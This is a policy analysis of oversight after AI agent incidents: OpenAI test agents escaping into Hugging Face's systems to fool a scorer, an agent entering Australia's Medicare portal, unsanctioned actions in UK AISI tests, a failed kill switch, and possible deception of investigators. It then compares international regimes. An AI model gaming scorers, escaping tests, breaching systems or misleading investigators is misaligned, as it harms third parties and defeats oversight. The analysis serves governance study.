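From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) gives the order of events in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer checking on its own data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

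The victim had therefore gone public four days before the developer knew of its own involvement. OpenAI conceded that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several of these signals.

Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July. The company could describe what had happened on its servers, but only OpenAI had the full records of the agents' work. OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done, as OpenAI (2026) explained in an update to its first statement. It also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which wrote a joint report. That report and OpenAI's own came out on 26 August.

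METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the invitation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned repairs. The investigators could explain much about why the agents attacked, but could not determine whether OpenAI's remedies would stop another attack.

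Within those limits, the investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and obtained about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 and widened the selection after the investigators pointed out that it was incomplete. The transcripts suggested that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face could hardly have established this motive from its own logs. Press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test, which many readers would have taken to mean that the agents were after the answers.

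OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from chains of thought, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but the statement gave METR a way to signal a serious disagreement.

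The invitation may also have affected the tone. The investigators write that they knew their report might discourage developers from letting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing future access.

Investigators with a legal right to the files would have faced the same amount of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found several errors in the agents' work and couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. A government that demanded the same files would need a lot of computing power and a way to check its own AI agents.

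METR argues that thorough investigations need more access than this, including the ability to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Searching the training data could matter most, because OpenAI had kept the earlier training incidents out of the investigation.

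METR and Redwood could publish findings but could not order changes. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter from AI policy and research leaders urging the government to open an independent investigation, supported by auditors. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days

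Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to trace how the news spread. All its times are Australian, which probably explains why The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* dates the intrusion to 18 June.

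| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 9 |
| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 23 September | 4 |

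The Australian government received notice 83 days after the intrusion, and for about 54 of those days OpenAI didn't know about it either. A duty to report within two days of discovery would have reduced the wait to about 56 days. Only better monitoring could have reduced it further.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this had enabled OpenAI to notify the government of New South Wales within 48 hours of another intrusion, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). One quick report is encouraging, though OpenAI made it while already under intense scrutiny in Australia.

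The government was slow as well. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the fault on 15 September, rated its impact as "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The AI Safety Institute, the government's specialist body on such agents, learned of the incident four days later, the same day a ministerial adviser had asked whether anyone had contacted it, "as we will get asked when they were advised". A duty to report will help little if the office that receives the report doesn't recognise its importance.

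OpenAI and Services Australia both wanted to control when the public found out about the breach. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement.

Australian officials could check OpenAI's account against their own logs and look for activity the company hadn't mentioned, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. But they depended on OpenAI to understand the agent's behaviour, and the directorate had to arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco.

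Parliament could question the companies in public. At the October hearing, Kwon apologised and called OpenAI's response inadequate. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Members of parliament presumably could not verify this. Both companies acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify the government, and said they would welcome a law on notification, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

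The main government inquiry looked mostly at the government itself. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes a rapid review of "Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident". Services Australia helped run the review, even though its own handling of the email was an obvious subject for it. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government published 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the recommendations follow from what the reviewers found.

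### A tester's own incident

External testing can itself cause an incident. In UK AISI's live-internet test of 25 to 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, some against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

About 8 per cent of the runs involved an unsanctioned action. If each new run independently carried the same risk, a tester who did just 20 runs would have an 82 per cent chance of at least one such action. Testers would then have to plan for these incidents as a normal part of this kind of testing. UK AISI began its test only four days after OpenAI had admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face. Live access made the test more realistic but exposed people outside it to some of the risk.

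The institute published an incident report, which METR cited on 26 August, so the public learned of the episode within about a month, much faster than in the Medicare case. However, the institute itself had run the test, investigated what went wrong and written the account. British ministers can order it to change its methods, which they can't do with a developer's internal tests.

*Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons committee report, proposes a separate regulator with legal power to pause high-risk training and testing, while UK AISI supplies technical evidence (summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). The regulator could also review UK AISI's own tests if Parliament gave it that task. Developers in Britain currently have no duty to report incidents or near misses, which the committee lists among ten weaknesses.

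### Who could force a change

| Incident | Who detected it | Who investigated, and with what access | Who was told, and when | Who could force a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were responsible | OpenAI, using its own records; METR and Redwood, by invitation; Hugging Face, on its own systems | The public, by Hugging Face on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI, over its own testing |
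| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI, using its own records; Australian agencies, using their own logs and OpenAI's answers | Services Australia, on 10 September; the public, on 23 September | OpenAI, over its agents; the Australian government, over its portal |
| UK AISI test, July | UK AISI | UK AISI, using its own records | The public, by 26 August | UK AISI and British ministers |

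In all three cases, whoever ran the agents held the best evidence and could change how they operated. The other parties could protect their own systems, ask questions and publish what they learned.

The pattern fits the view that developers have most of the capacity, but three cases are too few to establish it, and OpenAI was the developer in two of them. The evidence is also uneven. The public can follow the government's delays almost hour by hour because a senator asked for the Medicare correspondence. Nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable record of the 29 days between 12 August and 10 September, when the company knew about the intrusion but hadn't reported it. Australian officials may look worse than they should because they had to release their emails.

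Developers sometimes used their control over their own work to stop it. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's safety standards in internal tests, Fladgate reports. But a developer's control can fail. During an incident on 20 September, an automatic kill switch didn't work, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Two days before that incident, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had ordered experts to recommend stronger safety laws within two months and work towards a kill switch for frontier models.

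### What bodies with mandates did

In late August, within weeks of getting its new enforcement powers under the AI Act, the European Commission issued binding requests for information. The requests could give officials facts that METR had been able to get only by invitation. But the public may never see the answers, and a request doesn't by itself stop a dangerous test.

The Commission also sought cooperation. In mid-September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow development. She promised to work with Canada, Britain and other partners on model evaluation and AI security, according to Fladgate. The Commission's legal powers may have made its invitations to the labs harder to refuse.

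On 9 October, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. By then, OpenAI had disclosed intrusions involving American federal agencies too. The demand will have the most effect if developers expect consequences for not reporting. The White House accord provides for none, but the administration has informal influence, as it showed when it interrupted UK AISI's access.

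Governments used the UN General Assembly to draw attention to the problem, both individually and as a group. The Straits Times reported that Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a call for control of frontier models on the sidelines of the Assembly, and that Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing it on 21 September. Albanese raised the Medicare breach in his address to the Assembly on 24 September.

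The UN Panel's preliminary report came out before any of the three incidents became public. The Panel can discuss them in a later report, but it has no right to OpenAI's transcripts or Australia's unpublished findings. The registry of serious incidents that 400 scientists requested in October would help the Panel only if someone had a duty to supply it with information.

The OECD's recommendation and the Network's mission statement give no right to such records either, but the Network can help with methods. The Hugging Face investigation showed why the Network's advice on usable logs matters. The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, so the METR team had to reconstruct the times. Good logs would help any investigator, whether a regulator or an invited team.

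### Australia's proposed rules

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. The review had recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, but ministers announced the same day that they would legislate for it. A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

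Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish their safety and security frameworks;
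- respond to updated rules as the technology changes.

The duty to maintain controls during development addresses a weakness that a law about finished products would miss. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI without all the safeguards on its public models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the public safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. METR didn't test that claim, but thought the cyber-abuse filters, one of those safeguards, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A regulator that examined only the public models might therefore have found little wrong.

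The government hasn't yet defined a frontier AI company or a notifiable incident, set a deadline for reporting or fixed the size of the penalties. In September, a minister hoped to introduce bills before the end of the year and pass them in early 2027, Infobae reports, but by November the government planned to introduce them in 2027. Meanwhile, the Department of Home Affairs, which doesn't need the developers' permission to review government systems, has ordered a stocktake of them by March to find those that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

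The government must also decide how much to protect a company that reports its own mistakes. The rapid review recommended exploring limits on how officials may use such reports. These limits would encourage openness, but if they are too broad, a careless company could escape punishment by reporting promptly. A parliamentary committee's final report proposes a compromise, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators couldn't base a penalty on certain information that a company had to disclose, but they could still investigate independently and punish the company for what they found.

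Criminal law is another option. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police had not investigated the Medicare intrusion because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which could hold a company responsible for inadequate precautions even if nobody there intended the agent to break in. Prosecutors would still need evidence about those precautions, and most of it would be in the company's files overseas.

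Inspecting foreign laboratories is the hardest part of the Australian committee's plan. In October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That condition would not affect companies that train their models elsewhere. For them, the final report suggests meeting the evaluation requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. Australia would then rely partly on British and American institutes, which themselves depend on companies to grant access voluntarily.

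## Older international regimes: what the comparative studies find

States have been founding intergovernmental organisations for two centuries, so researchers can compare the ones that worked with the ones that didn't. Two political scientists have done this statistically, and both concluded that a strong founding text is a poor guide to how well a body works later.

### Powers on paper and in practice

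In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall (2017) asked why some international organisations perform better than others. He compared 53 of them using performance ratings that five donor governments (Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden) produced between 2008 and 2013. The British and Australian ratings, which were the most thorough, covered whether an organisation achieved its aims, whether it was cost-effective, and how well it responded to governments, businesses and civil society.

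He then scored each organisation's policy autonomy, meaning its freedom to make policy without interference from member states. The score is the sum of six numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- three for whether the permanent staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing body's agenda;
- one for how the governing body decides (1 for majority voting, 0.5 for a larger majority, 0 for unanimity);
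- one for the share of contributions that come from donors other than states;
- one for the share of income that the organisation earns itself.

Lall calculated two autonomy scores for each organisation. He used charters and rules of procedure to score autonomy on paper, and financial accounts and a survey of the organisations' heads to score autonomy in practice. The two scores differed, even after rounding, in almost four-fifths of the organisations.

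Greater autonomy in practice was associated with better performance, and the relationship was statistically significant for every government's ratings except Denmark's. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.11 higher for each extra point of autonomy in practice. Autonomy on paper had no significant relationship with any of the ratings.

The FAO and the World Food Programme, two UN food agencies, illustrate the difference. Both had nearly universal membership and about 4,000 staff each, but the World Food Programme was among the best-rated bodies and the FAO among the worst. The FAO's formal rules have its director-general propose the programme and budget and member states decide most questions by majority vote, but in practice committees of state delegates wrote the proposals and the members decided almost everything by consensus. In the FAO's early years, food-exporting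 countries vetoed a staff plan for an emergency food reserve because they feared it would lower prices.

Organisations had more autonomy in practice where they had close partners with their own resources, and where their work was too technical for governments to second-guess easily. The UN Panel's work is technical, but it has few donors and therefore few allies to turn to if states start to interfere.

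The ratings are a weak point because the donors were judging bodies they pay for, as AidData's *How effective and accountable are international development organizations?* acknowledges. A donor may call a body effective because it does what the donor wants. Lall replies that the five sets of ratings broadly agree with each other and with surveys that include people in developing countries. But all five governments used those surveys in preparing their ratings, so some of the agreement was built in.

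Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because states may give more freedom to organisations that already perform well. Lall tried to separate them with a statistical method that uses the technical complexity of an organisation's work as a stand-in for autonomy. The method is valid only if complexity affects performance solely through autonomy, which he concedes he can't verify. In his 2023 book, *Making International Institutions Work*, he argues that autonomy and performance reinforce each other. A 2024 review of the book points out that organisations with similar autonomy still perform very differently, and suggests that some international officials are more ambitious than others.

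More than three-quarters of the organisations work on development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health, so the study is weak evidence about bodies that inspect dangerous technology. It does show that a small group can do well. One of the top-rated bodies, the Private Infrastructure Development Group, had nine member states and fewer than 50 staff.

### Alive, dormant or dead

An organisation can also survive for decades while doing very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations that existed at some time between 1948 and 2013 to promote free trade among their members. She estimated how much the members of each would normally trade with each other, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common language. She then put each organisation into one of three categories for each year:

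- alive, if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as she had predicted;
- a "zombie", if it still operated but its members traded less than that;
- dead, if the standard yearbook of international organisations left it out or described it as inactive.

In a typical year since 1948, about 52 per cent of trade bodies were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. *Death of international organizations* gives a much higher death rate, with more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 now gone. The two figures are compatible because the higher one is a running total over two centuries.

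Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their officials had real autonomy and their headquarters were in a place where people wanted to work. She measured a city's attractiveness by the hardship pay the US State Department offers its staff there, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50 per cent of salary in Freetown. Caribbean governments placed the secretariat of their trade organisation in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous. Conditions later worsened, and consultants reported that young recruits stayed only long enough to improve their CVs. An AI body would find it even harder to attract and keep staff, because it would have to compete for them with AI developers.

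Trade is a crude measure of success because it undervalues organisations like the Economic Community of West African States, which achieved little on trade but built what many people consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping arrangements. States might also put an organisation in an unattractive city because they already expect it to fail. Gray tried to allow for this by comparing how members voted at the UN, on the theory that states with similar interests have less reason to design a body to fail. But voting records can't capture everything that governments privately expected.

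Gray's later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), replaces the three categories with four: life, stagnation, change and decline. Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and output with its own past, and stresses that activity isn't the same as effectiveness. Stagnation can be useful. The body that ran the Marshall Plan in Europe lost its main purpose in the 1950s but kept meeting, which gave its members a place to negotiate its 1961 conversion into the OECD.

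She also separates two causes of low output. Sometimes governments won't authorise any action, and sometimes they want action but the organisation lacks the staff or skills to take it. More money helps only in the second case. For instance, a bigger budget would let the UN Panel meet more often but wouldn't get it a developer's private test results.

At two years old, the Network is too young for this kind of diagnosis. Gray noted in 2018 that failing organisations often change their names to revive themselves, and that one attempt at cooperation in Central Asia went through five versions in about twenty years. The Network has also changed its name, which might look like a bad sign, but it has since completed its first guidance document. Whether it keeps producing such work will be a better test than how often it meets.

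### Four ways to divide the labour

Both scholars focus on what an organisation's own staff can do. In four older regimes, governments gave much of the work to other people. The staff numbers below are rounded and date from the mid-2020s.

| Body | Its own staff | Who else does the work | What makes the work count as international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Fewer than 20 in the secretariat | Unpaid authors, and support units that a few governments pay for | Agreed methods |
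| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | About 2,500 | Specialists and laboratories in member states | A right of inspection |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | About 500 | Designated national laboratories | Accreditation |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | None | Navies, customs services and police forces | Shared political interest |

The IPCC does no climate research of its own. For the first part of its sixth assessment, published in 2021, 234 authors, none of them paid by the panel, assessed more than 14,000 publications and dealt with about 78,000 review comments. Their work becomes an international assessment through rules that governments agreed in advance for choosing authors, answering reviewers and expressing uncertainty. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. Governments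 then approve the summary line by line.

The weak point in this arrangement is that each working group depends on a support unit whose main funder is usually a single government. In early 2025, the United States stopped funding the unit for the group on cutting emissions. That group, one of the panel's three, lost much of its practical support even though the panel's mandate had not changed.

The IAEA relies much more on its own employees. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, measure the material there and compare the results with what the state has declared. Member states run support programmes that develop equipment, train inspectors and lend experts. A network of approved laboratories analyses samples. A laboratory in one country can contribute to a finding about another, but only because the inspected state has signed an agreement that gives the agency access.

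A state keeps some control even when the agency has a right to inspect. Under these agreements, a government can refuse individual inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it withdrew its approval of several of the agency's most experienced ones.

The OPCW, which enforces the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, also has its own inspectors, but it sends samples that need outside analysis to at least two designated laboratories. To become and remain designated, a laboratory must have a recognised quality certificate and do well in regular proficiency tests. In each test, the OPCW sends samples without revealing what they contain, and the laboratory normally has 15 days to identify the relevant chemicals. The OPCW can suspend a laboratory that does badly.

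The OPCW used this system after a nerve agent poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018. British government scientists had already identified the substance, but Britain was also accusing Russia of the attack. The OPCW collected its own samples and sent them to designated laboratories, which confirmed the British finding. This gave Britain a result that didn't depend on its own scientists.

The Proliferation Security Initiative has no charter, secretariat or budget. President George W. Bush announced it in 2003, after Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen in December 2002 but had to release it because they had no legal ground to keep the cargo. More than 100 governments have since endorsed the initiative's principles, promising to help stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. But each government acts under its own laws, and boarding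 a foreign ship at sea usually requires the consent of the country where it is registered.

Such a loose arrangement makes it very hard to establish what the initiative has achieved. In October 2003, Germany and Italy had a ship, the *BBC China*, diverted and searched while it was taking centrifuge parts to Libya. American officials presented this as a success for the initiative, but a former State Department official said that the operation was separate. The governments involved might well have cooperated without the initiative. Assessing the Paris Call in a few years could present the same difficulty, because its signatories were already doing some of what they promised.

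### When the object is a model

AI models change much faster than anything these four bodies deal with. The IPCC took about eight years to complete its sixth assessment, while UK AISI got noticeably different results from two versions of Claude Mythos Preview within about a month. The IAEA also works to deadlines, traditionally aiming to detect the loss of weapons-ready material within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year. But unlike uranium, a model can become more dangerous when someone finds a better way to prompt it. A certificate for a model would have to name the exact version and the tools that came with it, and would need renewing whenever either changed.

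Private ownership need not prevent international inspection. The OPCW inspects commercial chemical plants, and the IAEA inspects privately run nuclear sites. In both cases, the state has accepted inspections by treaty and requires companies to comply through its own law. The rules also let companies protect trade secrets unrelated to the inspection. AI lacks these state commitments. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no law requiring them to admit international inspectors and has signed no treaty that would require such a law.

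Proficiency tests could be the easiest part of the chemical regime to copy. An organiser could take an open-weight model, train a hidden fault into it, and ask each institute to find the fault within a fixed time. Ministers in other countries would then have some reason to trust the institutes that succeeded. The Network's joint exercises compared methods but didn't certify anyone. A negative result would still be weaker evidence in AI testing than in chemistry. A laboratory that fails to find a nerve agent can usually say how small an amount it would have detected, but testers who fail to get a dangerous answer from a model can't be nearly as sure that nobody else will.

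AI governance also lacks an agreed quantity to measure. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a first nuclear bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh the material present and work out whether that much is missing.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used to train a model. Belfield argues that frontier training resembles nuclear activity because the infrastructure is easy to detect and the chips can be counted. He wrote in 2024 that 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) had become the standard threshold for closer scrutiny. But the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of that amount, poses systemic risk, and the American order that used the higher number has since lapsed.

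Counting chips isn't enough either. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could use 29,000 chips for 100 days or 290,000 chips for ten days. An inspector would also need to know how long the chips ran and what they were doing.

The threshold is also unstable, unlike the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms of plutonium, an amount as dangerous now as when the agency adopted it. Belfield explains that governments use computing power only as a proxy for danger, because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. They meant to raise the threshold over time so that it would affect only a few frontier models. But better training methods reduce the computing needed to produce a dangerous model. If the computing needed for a given ability halves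 every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train takes an eighth of that after three years, and a regulator that had raised its threshold would miss it.

### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Hatz's review lists critics' objections to the nuclear analogy: AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware; software is hard to detect; private companies lead AI development; and governments disagree about the risks. Some critics also stress that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules, so even an exact copy of it would have weaknesses.

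Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies are very different, because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, can show which policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her main cautionary example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in the American lead. One of the works she reviews concludes that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

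This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that an AI body modelled on the IAEA would work, and Hatz doesn't claim that it does. Her sample also favours the analogy, because she included only works that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations for AI and left out those that discuss the comparison without examining the nuclear side closely. The 43 works therefore exclude many sceptics. She also notes that there are very few historical cases of this kind, so nobody can know whether a better-drafted Baruch Plan would have succeeded.

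The disagreement is narrower on verification, which means checking whether states are keeping an agreement. Mauricio Baker, a researcher in Hatz's review, concluded that the difficulties with AI could be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments focus on chips and develop verification methods early. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controls on computing power, point to two limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find, and once a trained model's weights leak, people can copy them without a large stock of chips. Both arguments can be right, because inspectors might be able to confirm that nobody in a country is training a very large new model, yet miss a stolen one already running there.

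Some lessons from the nuclear industry don't depend on anything an inspector can weigh or count. Power stations and airlines have long had systems for reporting accidents and near misses. One author in the review used these systems to argue that AI developers should decide in advance which events they must report. Neither Australia's planned reporting law nor the warning channel between the United States and China has a published definition of reportable events yet.

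## Institutional mapping: how coalitions connect to umbrella bodies

No body in international AI governance can overrule another. The OECD can revise its recommendation without asking the UN, the Network can publish testing advice that the UN Panel disagrees with, and a government that dislikes one forum can work through another. Political scientists call such a set of overlapping institutions, with no hierarchy among them, a regime complex. Their maps show which kinds of body exist and how much formal structure each has, but not what passes between the coalitions and the umbrella bodies, which has to be studied case by case.

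### Two maps of the field

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, summarise the result: the institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and divide the labour only weakly, so many do similar things. The overlap appears to be mainly in setting principles. The UN, the OECD, the G7 and the AI summits have all issued principles or declarations, while, according to the testing records, only a few national institutes have tested unreleased models.

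Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, coded just 15 institutions and texts. They chose them to represent Western and like-minded bodies, universal ones, regional groups in the Global South and Chinese-led initiatives. One was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed in 2025. From public documents, they worked out who may join each body and which principles it emphasises. They gave each principle 0, 0.5 or 1 and combined five of them:

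Orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU AI Act scores −2, the lowest possible score, and WAICO scores +2. Of the 15, only WAICO and the Chinese declaration that preceded it in 2023 are open to every state and lean strongly towards sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second centre of AI governance is forming around those two aims.

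The conclusion depends on fine judgements. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to every state and scores +1, against +1.5 for the Chinese declaration. That gap is the smallest step on the scale, so a coder who read one principle differently could close it. The formula also adds three principles and subtracts two, so a body that gave full weight to all five would score +1, which means zero isn't neutral. Guey and colleagues accept that other readers might score some cases differently, and they haven't yet tested whether independent coders would agree.

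Guey and colleagues' finding about development is better supported. They scored each body from 0 to 2 for its emphasis on closing the gap between countries with and without AI. Of the eight Western and like-minded bodies, six scored 0 and none scored 2. Six of the other seven scored 2. Guey and colleagues defend leaving out the International Telecommunication Union, which has universal membership and has long worked to narrow the digital divide. They argue that it is a technical agency, and that no general-purpose body for AI governance combines open membership with a development agenda.

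### Formal machinery and capacity

Guey and colleagues also scored each case from 0 to 5 for formalisation, giving one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a clear list of members. A law such as the AI Act is scored on the authorities that carry it out. The table lists some of these scores alongside what each body can do about a frontier model, according to its founding text and the testing records.

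| Body or text | Who may join | Orientation | Formalisation | What it can do about a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 5 | The Commission can demand access and fine the developer |
| Council of Europe convention | States that share its values | −1.5 | 4 | Nothing until it enters into force |
| OECD AI principles | States that meet a capability test | −1.0 | 4 | Nothing |
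| The Network | States that share its values | −1.0 | 3 | Nothing itself; some members test models by agreement |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 3 | Nothing |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | A club of states | −1.0 | 2 | Nothing |
| WAICO, as proposed in June 2026 | Any state | +2.0 | 1 | Nothing |

Formalisation and capacity go together at the top of the table, where the Commission has both a full set of institutions and real powers. Below that, the score is a poor guide to capacity. The Council of Europe's convention scores 4, although only the EU had ratified it by late October. The Network and the UN bodies both score 3, but the Network's members include Britain and the United States, whose institutes have examined models before release. The Bletchley summit scores 2, although it led to the International AI Safety Report.

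One reason is that the score records whether a part exists but not how large it is. A secretariat earns one point whether it has a few borrowed officials or 2,500 employees. The score also leaves out access to models, which no charter or budget can replace. And because Guey and colleagues included only international arrangements, their map omits UK AISI and CAISI, which do much of the publicly known government testing.

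Some scores are debatable even as measures of formality. The Network's mission statement sets up no secretariat, fee or voting rules, so it supports only two points, one for a charter and one for a list of members. The third point must be based on something outside that text.

The Western and like-minded bodies average 3.4 points and the others 1.9, so the richer countries' bodies have more institutional machinery, which could help them last. But Lall's study of 53 international organisations found no significant relationship between formal autonomy and performance, and there is little reason to expect AI bodies to be different.

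### Feeding work in and joining the larger body

A coalition can hand its work to an umbrella body, as the G7 did with its code of conduct for AI developers. The G7's leaders agreed on the code in October 2023, at the end of talks known as the Hiroshima Process. The code lists eleven actions, including testing models before release and sharing information about incidents. The G7 has no permanent staff to ask companies whether they have taken those actions, but the OECD does. In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire based on the code, and about twenty organisations answered in the first round.

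The G7 governments supplied the rules, and the OECD, a larger organisation, supplied the officials, the forms and the website. This is the arrangement Hagebölling described, in which a small informal group steers a more formal body. It allowed the code to outlast any one G7 presidency, but it didn't let anyone examine a model more closely. Companies describe their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, so a developer that tests carelessly could still make a good impression with well-written answers.

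The Global Partnership on AI joined the OECD. Its 15 founding members, mostly advanced economies, launched it in 2020 and committed to AI that respects human rights and their shared democratic values. The OECD hosted its secretariat from the start. In July 2024 the two combined their AI work under the partnership's name, with 44 member countries.

Six of the 44 were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The merger let them take part in this work on an equal footing without joining the OECD. This widened participation in the OECD's work and gave the coalition a permanent host. The map by Guey and colleagues still counts the coalition and the OECD separately.

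The merger was easy partly because the staff already worked in the same organisation and because the partnership mostly produced public research and advice. The Network would be harder to absorb. Its most capable members hold developers' secrets under agreements that name a particular institute, and a developer that trusts UK AISI might not want to share them with an organisation that has dozens of member governments. An umbrella body could take over the Network's guidance and meetings far more easily than its members' access to models.

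### The organisation in Shanghai

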